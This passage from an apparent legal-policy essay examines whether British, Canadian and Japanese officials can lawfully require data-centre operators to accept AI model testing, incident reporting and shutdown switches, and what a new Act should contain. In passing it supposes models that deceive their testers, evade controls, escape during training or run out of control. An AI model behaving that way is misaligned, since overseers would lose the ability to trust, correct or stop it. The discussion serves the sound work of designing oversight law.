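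The rule would help the minister in the earlier example whose town really was running out of water, but not one whose only reason for refusing was AI safety. Judges are not supposed to guess what officials might have done. In a case about 473 houses on the Isle of Wight, the council had failed to publish its agreement with the developer before granting permission. The Court of Appeal could not tell whether public comments would have changed the developer's financial contribution, so it did not apply the rule. Green and Rowlands advise public bodies that want to rely on the rule to explain fully in a witness statement how they made the decision.

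An operator that wins in England seldom recovers the cost of the delay. Public bodies do not owe damages just because they acted unlawfully, so the operator would have to prove a separate wrong, such as misfeasance in public office.

### Canada and Japan

Canadian courts usually set an unreasonable decision aside and send it back to the official. They may decline to send it back if only one result is possible, as the Supreme Court did in Vavilov. They can also find that officials broke the law without stopping the project. In 2010 the Supreme Court declared that federal officials had used the wrong procedure to assess the Red Chris copper and gold mine in British Columbia, but did not order a new assessment. MiningWatch, the campaign group that sued, had brought a test case and had no financial stake in the mine. The operator of a half-built data centre could cite that ruling against a campaign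 group, though it would be less persuasive against a neighbour who had suffered a real loss.

In Japan, suing does not stop construction, so neighbours have to ask separately for a stay. They also have limited time, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that once a building is finished, nobody can seek annulment of the official confirmation that its plan meets the rules. But in 2009 neighbours in Tokyo's Shinjuku ward won annulment of the confirmation for an almost completed block of flats because its access was too narrow.

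A Japanese court can also give a "circumstances judgment", which declares an act unlawful but leaves it in force because annulment would seriously harm the public interest. The court has to consider how much the claimant would lose and whether anyone will compensate them. In the best-known example, the Sapporo District Court held in 1997 that the government had unlawfully taken land from members of the indigenous Ainu people for the Nibutani Dam in Hokkaido, because it had given too little thought to the effect on their culture. By then the dam was finished and the reservoir was full, so the court let the decision stand. The case for such a judgment would be much weaker for a half-built private data centre.

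If an operator asked a court to annul a testing requirement, a ministry might make the same argument, that annulment would endanger the public. A court ought to be wary of this, because accepting it too readily would weaken the limits in a statute whenever a government felt strongly about its aim.

Japan is probably the best of the three countries for an operator seeking damages. A claimant under the State Redress Act does not need to have the decision annulled first, so an operator that has missed the six-month deadline for seeking annulment can usually still claim damages within three years of learning about its loss. The bathhouse company and the Shinagawa developer recovered damages, but the exhibition organisers in the COCOM case lost because the court found no negligence.

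### Why an operator might sign anyway

An operator can be sure that a demand is unlawful and still have good reason to accept it. Suppose the company has already committed £3 billion to land, chips and generators, and its capital costs 8 per cent a year. A 16-month dispute would cost it about £320 million before legal fees, and an English court would probably not make the government pay. Letting the AI Security Institute examine a model for a few weeks would cost far less.

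The company will also need the same officials again, perhaps to approve a substation, a second building or a new investor, and it may worry that they will quietly hold the lawsuit against it. Its prospects in court are also discouraging, at least when it challenges a national-security order. Michelmores, a law firm, warns investors that judges may defer heavily to ministers even where the procedure was flawed.

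Under English planning law, an operator that sues to escape a condition requiring model testing also risks losing its right to build. If a court finds that the condition is unlawful and was fundamental to the permission, the whole permission may fall.

### Promises without a formal decision

Officials can make a challenge less likely by obtaining the promise in a letter or contract, which leaves no obvious decision to attack. In Japan this may defeat an annulment claim, because courts there annul only "dispositions", broadly acts that directly determine somebody's legal rights, and administrative guidance does not normally count as one. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2005 for a recommendation not to open a hospital in Toyama, because a hospital that ignored it was almost certain to be excluded from the public health-insurance system. A request for AI testing might also qualify as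 a disposition if every operator that declined it then lost its permit.

English and Canadian judges are more willing than Japanese judges to look past an arrangement's legal form to its substance, and could review a policy of favouring companies that sign a promise. But a company that signed and got its permit has little reason to challenge the policy, and its rivals may never hear about the promise.

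According to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026), the developer of a disputed data centre at Iver accepted in April that it would have to make its environmental promises binding through a contract with the council. Those promises concerned matters such as low-carbon energy, which planners may consider. If a council made a similar planning agreement about model testing, it would have to publish the agreement, as the Isle of Wight case shows. A neighbour could then use the agreement as evidence that the council had granted permission for an improper reason.

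### Deciding again

A government that loses can often reach the same result by a lawful route. The farmers in Padfield won their case but did not get a better price, and TikTok kept its Canadian business only by giving undertakings in a second review. A minister who had unlawfully refused a data centre over AI safety could refuse it again over water if the evidence supported her. The company would argue that the new reason was a pretext, and the first judgment would make that easier to believe. But judges presume that officials act lawfully, and a different minister with a new engineering report might well succeed.

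Some governments do not need to make a new decision after losing in court. Japan's trade ministry kept enforcing the COCOM list for years after a court found that use of the Act unlawful, because exporters rarely sued.

### A safety rule that an operator can escape

A government that uses a doubtful power can't count on operators to keep complying once compliance becomes expensive. Suppose an operator accepts a condition that it must let the AI Security Institute test its models and must not release any that fail. Every model passes for three years, but then the institute finds that the newest one gives useful help with making a nerve agent. Holding the model back could cost the company much more than a lawsuit, so it would then ask its lawyers whether the condition was ever valid, and the government could lose the condition just when it needed it to stop a dangerous release.

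Short deadlines would not fully protect the government. An English developer can apply later to remove a planning condition, and a refusal gives it a new decision to challenge. An operator may also be able to wait until the authorities enforce a requirement and then argue that it was never valid, as the bathhouse company did successfully at its criminal trial. In England, whether a defendant can do this depends on the statute. In the late 1990s the House of Lords allowed a man prosecuted for smoking on a train to challenge the validity of the railway byelaw, although he lost. It did not allow a defendant in a planning prosecution to challenge an enforcement notice in the same way.

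The requirement would normally remain in force until a court ruled, and the operator could not count on having it suspended sooner. In the FTDI case, the court refused interim relief in January 2025, four months before the full hearing. Such a delay might give a government time to find another way to control the model. But if ten operators had accepted the same condition, a ruling in favour of one would show the other nine how to challenge it.

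## When new primary legislation is needed

Parliament could remove that weakness by requiring AI-safety commitments in an Act. Some requirements do not need a new Act. A minister can probably already make a foreign buyer continue a British laboratory's virus tests, and a council can certainly insist on fire precautions. But courts have identified several situations in which an existing power is not enough, and most of the commitments in the 300 MW example fall into at least one of them.

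### When an old power will not do

New primary legislation is usually needed because the minister's aim is not one the existing Act serves. A minister who is unsure could test this by drafting the decision letter. If she can justify refusing a grid connection only by describing a danger unrelated to electricity, she probably needs a new Act.

Her position is worse if the measure contradicts something in the Act. In the early 1970s Freddie Laker, who owned a small airline, planned Skytrain, a cheap service between London and New York. The Civil Aviation Authority, the industry's regulator, licensed it in 1972. A later government decided that British airlines should not compete with each other on long-haul routes, and in February 1976 the trade secretary issued guidance under which Laker would have lost his licence.

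The Civil Aviation Act 1971 allowed ministers to give the Civil Aviation Authority guidance, but it also listed the Authority's objectives. One was to give at least one major British airline outside the control of the state-owned British Airways the opportunity to provide services. In *Laker Airway Ltd v Department of Trade* (Court of Appeal, 1976, usually dated 1977), the judges held that the ministers' guidance was unlawful because it contradicted the objectives, even though both Houses of Parliament had approved it. According to the summary in *Laker Airways v Department of Trade*, they regarded guidance as help for the person making a decision, which "does not compel any particular decision".

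The minister had a stronger power that he had not used. He could give the Authority binding directions that overrode its objectives, but only on grounds listed in the Act, such as national security.

The contradiction was less obvious than it sounds, because another independent airline, British Caledonian, would still have had its own long-haul routes. In 1979 the Department of Trade's *Civil Aviation Act 1971 and the Policy Guidance* still described the court's reading of the objective as "unexpected". But the government did not appeal. UK Parliament's *HC Deb 14 February 1977* records the new trade secretary, Edmund Dell, telling MPs that he would ask the American authorities to act on Laker's application. Skytrain began flying in September 1977.

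Parliament has also set objectives for Ofgem, including a duty to protect consumers. If a minister issued guidance telling Ofgem to keep frontier data centres off the grid until their owners accepted testing, the guidance would conflict with that duty wherever connecting them would lower other customers' bills.

A minister also may not bypass a scheme that Parliament has enacted. From 1964 the government compensated victims of violent crime under a scheme with no statutory basis, paying roughly what a court would have awarded. Parliament wrote the scheme into the Criminal Justice Act 1988 but let the Home Secretary decide when those sections would take effect, and no Home Secretary ever brought them into force. In 1994 the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, introduced a cheaper scheme with a fixed sum for each type of injury. He relied on the prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without any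 Act.

Several trade unions whose members risked violence at work took Howard to court. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (House of Lords, 1995), known as the Fire Brigades Union case, the judges ruled against him by three to two. He did not have to start the statutory scheme on any particular date. But The Independent's *Injury tariff scheme ruled unlawful* explains that he could not introduce a different one until Parliament repealed the sections it had passed. Lord Mustill, dissenting, worried that judges were intruding on a matter between ministers and Parliament. Parliament authorised a tariff scheme in a new Act later that year.

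No British Act yet contains a scheme for AI safety, so an operator could not use this ruling today. If Parliament enacts a procedure for testing models, with limits and rights of appeal, a planning minister who imposed tougher tests through building permits might be bypassing it. Ministers who want to keep their older powers would have to ensure that the new Act preserved them.

### Basic rights and clear words

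British courts also expect clear words before they accept that Parliament has authorised an interference with basic rights. In the most relevant old case, the Food Controller, a minister with wide emergency powers after the First World War, licensed a dairy company to buy milk on condition that it paid him two pence a gallon. The company agreed in writing, then refused to pay. The government sued and lost in 1922, because Parliament had not authorised the charge and the company's agreement could not supply the missing authority. If a minister required an operator to sign an agreement in order to get a permit, that agreement might likewise fail to give the minister powers that Parliament had not granted.

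In Ahmed (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered orders that froze the assets of people the Treasury suspected of terrorism. The United Nations Act 1946 allowed ministers to do whatever was "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain Security Council decisions. The judges held that these general words did not authorise such severe restrictions on reasonable suspicion, a test that went further than the Security Council had required. They also refused to suspend their ruling while the government found another solution.

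Requiring a company to accept outside testing is much less intrusive than freezing a person's assets. But a court would look for statutory wording that authorises each further step, such as entering the building, copying confidential model weights or making employees report incidents that could lead to their own prosecution. An indefinite shutdown would need even clearer wording, because it could destroy most of a data centre's value.

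An international agreement would not remove the need for legislation. British ministers can sign treaties under the prerogative, but a treaty does not change anyone's legal duties inside the UK until Parliament legislates. If the G20 adopted Burnham's Manchester Compact next year, a company that refused outside testing would still not be breaking British law. Canada follows the same rule.

### Japan's reservation of statute

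Japanese law states the point more directly, in the reservation of statute. The Constitution makes the Diet, Japan's parliament, the only body that can make law for the state. Under the Cabinet Act, a cabinet order may impose duties or restrict rights only if a statute delegates that authority, and a similar rule covers ministries. Cities can impose duties through ordinances but not through guidelines, as the city of Musashino found.

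The Supreme Court applied the rule even in an emergency. In 1980 a yacht club drove about a hundred steel piles into a river at Urayasu, near Tokyo, where boats might hit them in the dark. The mayor had them removed, although the town had not adopted the rules that would have given him power to do so. A resident sued to make him repay the cost. In 1991 the court held that the removal had no proper legal basis, but that the town could lawfully bear the cost because the danger had been urgent. A court might be similarly lenient with an official who cut the power to a runaway AI system, but it would not be with one who required every operator to install a shutdown switch, because there would be time to ask the Diet for a statute.

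Japan had no such statute when the Covid-19 pandemic began, and governors could do little more than ask restaurants to close early. In February 2021 the Diet let them issue orders and added fines for disobeying them. The next month Tokyo's governor ordered a restaurant chain, Global-Dining, to close its restaurants at 8 p.m., when the state of emergency had only a few days left. The company sued for a symbolic 104 yen. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court held that the order was unlawful because the governor had not shown a particular need for it so late in the emergency, but it awarded no damages because the governor had not been negligent. Officials still had to satisfy the new statute's conditions each time they used the power it gave them.

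### Pensions and telephone networks

Legislatures have often added a missing purpose to an old Act, as Japan did for export controls in 1987 and British Columbia did for data centres' electricity in 2025.

After the Supreme Court ruled that British ministers could not use pensions guidance to enforce foreign policy, Parliament changed the pensions Act through section 100 of the Public Service Pensions and Judicial Offices Act 2022. Robert Jenrick, the responsible minister at the time of the ruling, proposed the amendment after he left the government. Ministers may now issue guidance or directions on investment decisions that would be improper for local government pension funds to make in light of UK foreign and defence policy.

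Section 100's few words met the objections of both Lord Wilson and Lord Carnwath, because they mention foreign policy and authorise directions, which bind local authorities. Parliament had responded in slightly less than two years. A later bill to stop councils, universities and other public bodies from boycotting foreign countries was much broader and more controversial, and it lapsed when the 2024 election was called.

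The government's handling of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, is a closer parallel to AI. In July 2020 ministers announced that British phone companies must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027. Ministers were then relying mainly on the companies' willingness to follow official advice. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave the policy legal force by letting a minister designate a supplier and restrict how telecoms companies use its products, if this is necessary for national security and proportionate. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover. In October 2022 the government used the power to give 35 operators binding directions about Huawei.

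The companies had begun complying before Parliament passed the Act, so voluntary commitments can be useful while a bill is pending. But the deadline was seven years away and removing the equipment was expensive, so any of the companies might have changed its mind. The Act protected the policy against that.

Canada took longer. It announced its own ban on Huawei's 5G equipment in May 2022 and introduced Bill C-26 the next month. The bill had nearly passed when the Senate corrected a drafting error in December 2024. The House of Commons then had to approve the text again, and the bill lapsed when the session ended in January 2025. The government had wanted companies to remove the 5G equipment by June 2024, but there was no Act to enforce that deadline.

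The replacement, Bill C-8, was introduced in June 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act*, 2026). The Commons amended it substantially and passed it in March 2026 (Fasken, *Bill C‑8 Passes House Of Commons*, 2026). It became law in mid-June, four years after its predecessor was introduced.

The first part adds the security of the telecoms system to the objectives in the Telecommunications Act. It also lets the cabinet and the industry minister direct companies to do, or stop doing, anything necessary to secure the system (openparliament.ca's *An Act respecting cyber security*, 2026). The old objectives already included reliable telephone services, and a government lawyer might have stretched these words to cover espionage, but the government chose to ask Parliament to change the law. The second part imposes cyber-security duties on operators of critical systems,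 but most of them will apply only from dates that the cabinet has yet to set (Osler's *Canada's Bill C-8*, 2026). Neither part is about AI-safety commitments, although both could help protect networks from an AI-assisted attack.

### The case for using old powers first

Officials can use an existing power immediately, which is its great advantage. In March 2020 ministers imposed the first English lockdown through regulations under a public-health Act of 1984. Simon Dolan, a businessman, argued that the Act allowed restrictions on particular people or groups but not on the whole country. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in December 2020. Parliament had rewritten the relevant part of the Act in 2008 with epidemics in mind, so ministers were using it for its purpose, though on an extraordinary scale.

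Existing powers are also flexible. AI is changing quickly, so a definition of frontier AI that looked sensible when MPs debated it might cover the wrong models two years later. Officials who negotiate with a few companies can learn which tests are useful before making them compulsory. The AI Security Institute already works this way. In October the AI minister reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the institute's scientists were testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

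But the same statement shows how fragile that arrangement is, because the government had spent the previous few weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. A statutory duty would not depend on goodwill, and it would also apply to companies that never needed a building permit or a foreign investor. Parliament could debate the duty, and companies would know what it required before they spent money on a site.

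Parliament can legislate quickly. Two weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling in Ahmed, it passed a temporary Act that kept the asset freezes in force, and it passed a fuller replacement before the end of the year. It passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week. But haste also causes problems. When prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges police had brought under the Coronavirus Act, they found that all of them were wrong.

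Ordinary bills take much longer. The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024, as NCSC's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Policy Statement* states, and it was still not law in early December 2026. Even after it passes, its duties will need secondary legislation and codes of practice before they take effect, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. This delay is long by the standards of AI development, though a 300 MW data centre may take as long to build.

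The argument over this bill's AI clause also shows that a statute can be too broad. In October Narayan said the government was considering how to make the bill cover "loss of control risks", for instance through near-miss reporting. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment the government tabled a week later as a way to understand AI cyber-security incidents and stop them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

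By contrast, Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests. A developer could come within the bill because an energy company or data centre used its model. She objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage, leaving perhaps one day for proper scrutiny. She also feared that companies would delay releasing models in Britain, and cited research finding that they had already delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases there compared with the United States.

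Her complaint about timing is fair, because scrutiny is one of the main reasons to prefer a new Act to an old power. Much of that scrutiny is lost if MPs have a day to consider a clause and ministers will decide nearly everything important in later regulations. But a broad AI clause is still easier to defend in court than a planning condition about model testing, because its text at least shows that Parliament meant to regulate AI.

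Parliament may also see less of how ministers use a statute than MPs expect. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked whether Parliament would have a way to scrutinise the bill's national-security directions even if ministers published them only in redacted form. The minister said yes. Two weeks later, Spencer complained that a follow-up letter said "something slightly different" (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026).

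The government would be foolish to wait for a new Act when an existing one already covers a sudden danger. The case for waiting is much stronger when the government wants a duty that will last for years.

### A new objective or a narrow power

The smallest legislative change, well short of a comprehensive AI Act, would be to add AI safety to the objectives of an existing Act, as Canada did with security in telecoms. A bill could do this in a sentence or two. If Parliament told Ofgem to consider the safety of AI systems that use large amounts of electricity, the subject would clearly be relevant to Ofgem's work.

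This would solve only part of the problem. Ofgem would have to consider AI safety, but it could decide that cheap and reliable electricity mattered more, and it has no experts in AI deception. The new objective would have little effect on data centres already connected to the grid, and a company could still train its model at a site with its own gas turbines. Canada's Parliament seems to have recognised that an objective alone would not be enough, because it added a power to direct companies at the same time.

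A narrow enabling power lets ministers impose requirements for one stated purpose, within limits set by the Act. The government proposed such a power over technology suppliers in its amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). A minister could direct an organisation that provides an essential service to restrict, modify or remove another company's products. She would have to judge that using the products posed a risk to national security and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. She would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier, and give reasons. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations specifying which organisations she could direct. There are exceptions for urgency and national security.

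These conditions would make an improper-purpose challenge much harder, because the text connects each requirement to a stated risk. But the power fits the 300 MW example badly. It would let the minister tell a hospital to stop using a dangerous model supplied by someone else, whereas the company in the example trains its own model in its own building, perhaps with no British customers.

Enabling powers also tend to grow. A House of Lords committee on delegated powers had criticised parts of the bill that would let ministers amend the future Act by regulations. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed removing two of those powers, including one that would have let ministers change how much consultation and parliamentary scrutiny a code of practice needed.

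### Emergency powers

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency statute, could cover an AI disaster. It applies to events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Human welfare includes health services, communications and the supply of food, water and energy. If a model in the 300 MW data centre were disabling hospitals, emergency regulations could probably require the operator to shut it down, and could also let the government take over the site.

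The UK government can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. The regulations must be urgently needed, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years, even during the pandemic.

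The 30-day limit rules out a standing programme of model testing. A minister who expected next year's models to be dangerous could not easily say that an emergency was "about to occur". The powers might also come too late, because an operator that had not already installed a secure way to receive and carry out an order might be unable to obey it quickly.

Similarly, under Canada's Emergencies Act, a national emergency must be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The federal government used the Act in February 2022 against truck drivers blocking central Ottawa, and two years later the Federal Court held that this was unreasonable, partly because the police had other powers. A Canadian government that invoked the Act to demand AI testing would first have to explain why a screening order or an ordinary bill would not be enough.

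In 2026, several politicians proposed more specific powers over British data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), which Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs supported. The amendment would let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption of essential services.

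Sobel's clause would require a report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order. Data centres would have to install suitable equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. If officials themselves closed premises or turned off systems to enforce those requirements, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel or vary the measures or order compensation.

One subsection would require ministers to publish guidance on how planning authorities and other public bodies should use their own powers to help data centres comply, and those bodies would have to have regard to it. That would probably make shutdown equipment a relevant consideration in planning decisions, because an Act, rather than a minister's policy, would require authorities to consider it. It would not obviously let a council demand outside testing, which the clause does not mention.

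The clause may also miss a model that escaped during training, before anyone outside the company had used it, because it covers only AI systems that a data centre makes available to many people in the UK or to essential services. The equipment rules also cover data centres used for training, so the company in the 300 MW example could have to install a switch that ministers had no power to use.

The Commons debated Sobel's clause with many others on 16 June (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). In the Lords, Clement-Jones then proposed an "AI kill switch" and emergency shutdowns of data centres, which he called a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Ministers were by then exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks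 (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Unlike a shutdown, blocking British access to a model would leave it running. This protects British users but would do little about a model that was attacking networks from elsewhere.

### Clauses for the 300 MW data centre

An Act that dealt adequately with the 300 MW example would start by stating its purpose. Parliament might say that the aim is to prevent serious harm from highly capable AI models, including accidental harm and harm outside the UK. Naming those two kinds of harm would settle the points on which a minister using a planning or screening law is weakest. "Safe and responsible AI" alone would be too vague a purpose, because ministers could use it to regulate matters as minor as a chatbot's politeness.

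The Act would then have to identify who owes the duties. A threshold in megawatts would be easy to measure, but it would also cover data centres used to store photographs, and a developer could avoid it by training across several smaller sites. It would be better to cover developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation or have specified dangerous abilities, and to let ministers update the threshold with Parliament's approval. Many data centres rent space to other companies, so their owners would need separate duties, such as knowing which customers are training frontier models and being able to cut their power.

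The testing clause should name the tester, probably the AI Security Institute, and give it a right of access before release and at specified stages of training. It should list the dangers the tests may cover, protect trade secrets and require a warrant for entry without consent. It must also specify the consequences of a bad result, because a duty to be tested is of limited use if the company can still release a model that fails.

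The drafters of an incident-reporting duty would have to define an incident. The duty might cover theft of model weights, a model that deceives its testers or evades their controls, and near misses that could have caused serious harm. A 24-hour deadline for a first report would match the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's deadline for serious cyber-attacks. Engineers will be more willing to report their mistakes if the Act limits the use of their reports as evidence against them.

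The shutdown power needs the tightest wording. A named minister should be able to order a shutdown only if the minister believes on reasonable grounds that a model poses a serious and imminent danger, and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The order should be able to require the developer to stop training or running the model wherever its servers are, because closing one building will achieve little if there is a copy abroad. The company should be able to get a court hearing within days. An order should expire unless the minister renews it, and the Act should specify who pays for the resulting losses if there was no danger.

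Drafters would also have to decide how the new Act affects the older powers. They could forbid planning, electricity and investment officials from demanding their own AI-safety commitments, which would give companies a single set of rules. Or they could let those officials refuse an application from a developer that was breaking the new Act. The second option is more powerful, but the new Act would have to name the older Acts it covered, since a general instruction to "support AI safety" would revive the argument about what each power is for.

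Canada's Parliament would have to base an AI safety Act on a subject within federal authority, most plausibly harm that crosses provincial borders. Japan's Diet would have to put the main duties in the statute and clearly limit what ministries may add. Otherwise, courts might strike down the ministries' rules, as they did the ban on online medicine sales.

The last clauses would deal with existing data centres. After C G Fry, a policy cannot take away a developer's rights under its planning permission, but an Act can. Parliament could give operators about a year to comply, and could require testing from companies that had promised it under a legally doubtful condition. It could also declare those conditions valid from the start, as it did with the Treasury's asset freezes in 2010. Replacing them from a fixed date would be fairer, because no company would then be penalised for ignoring a demand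 that was unlawful when officials made it.
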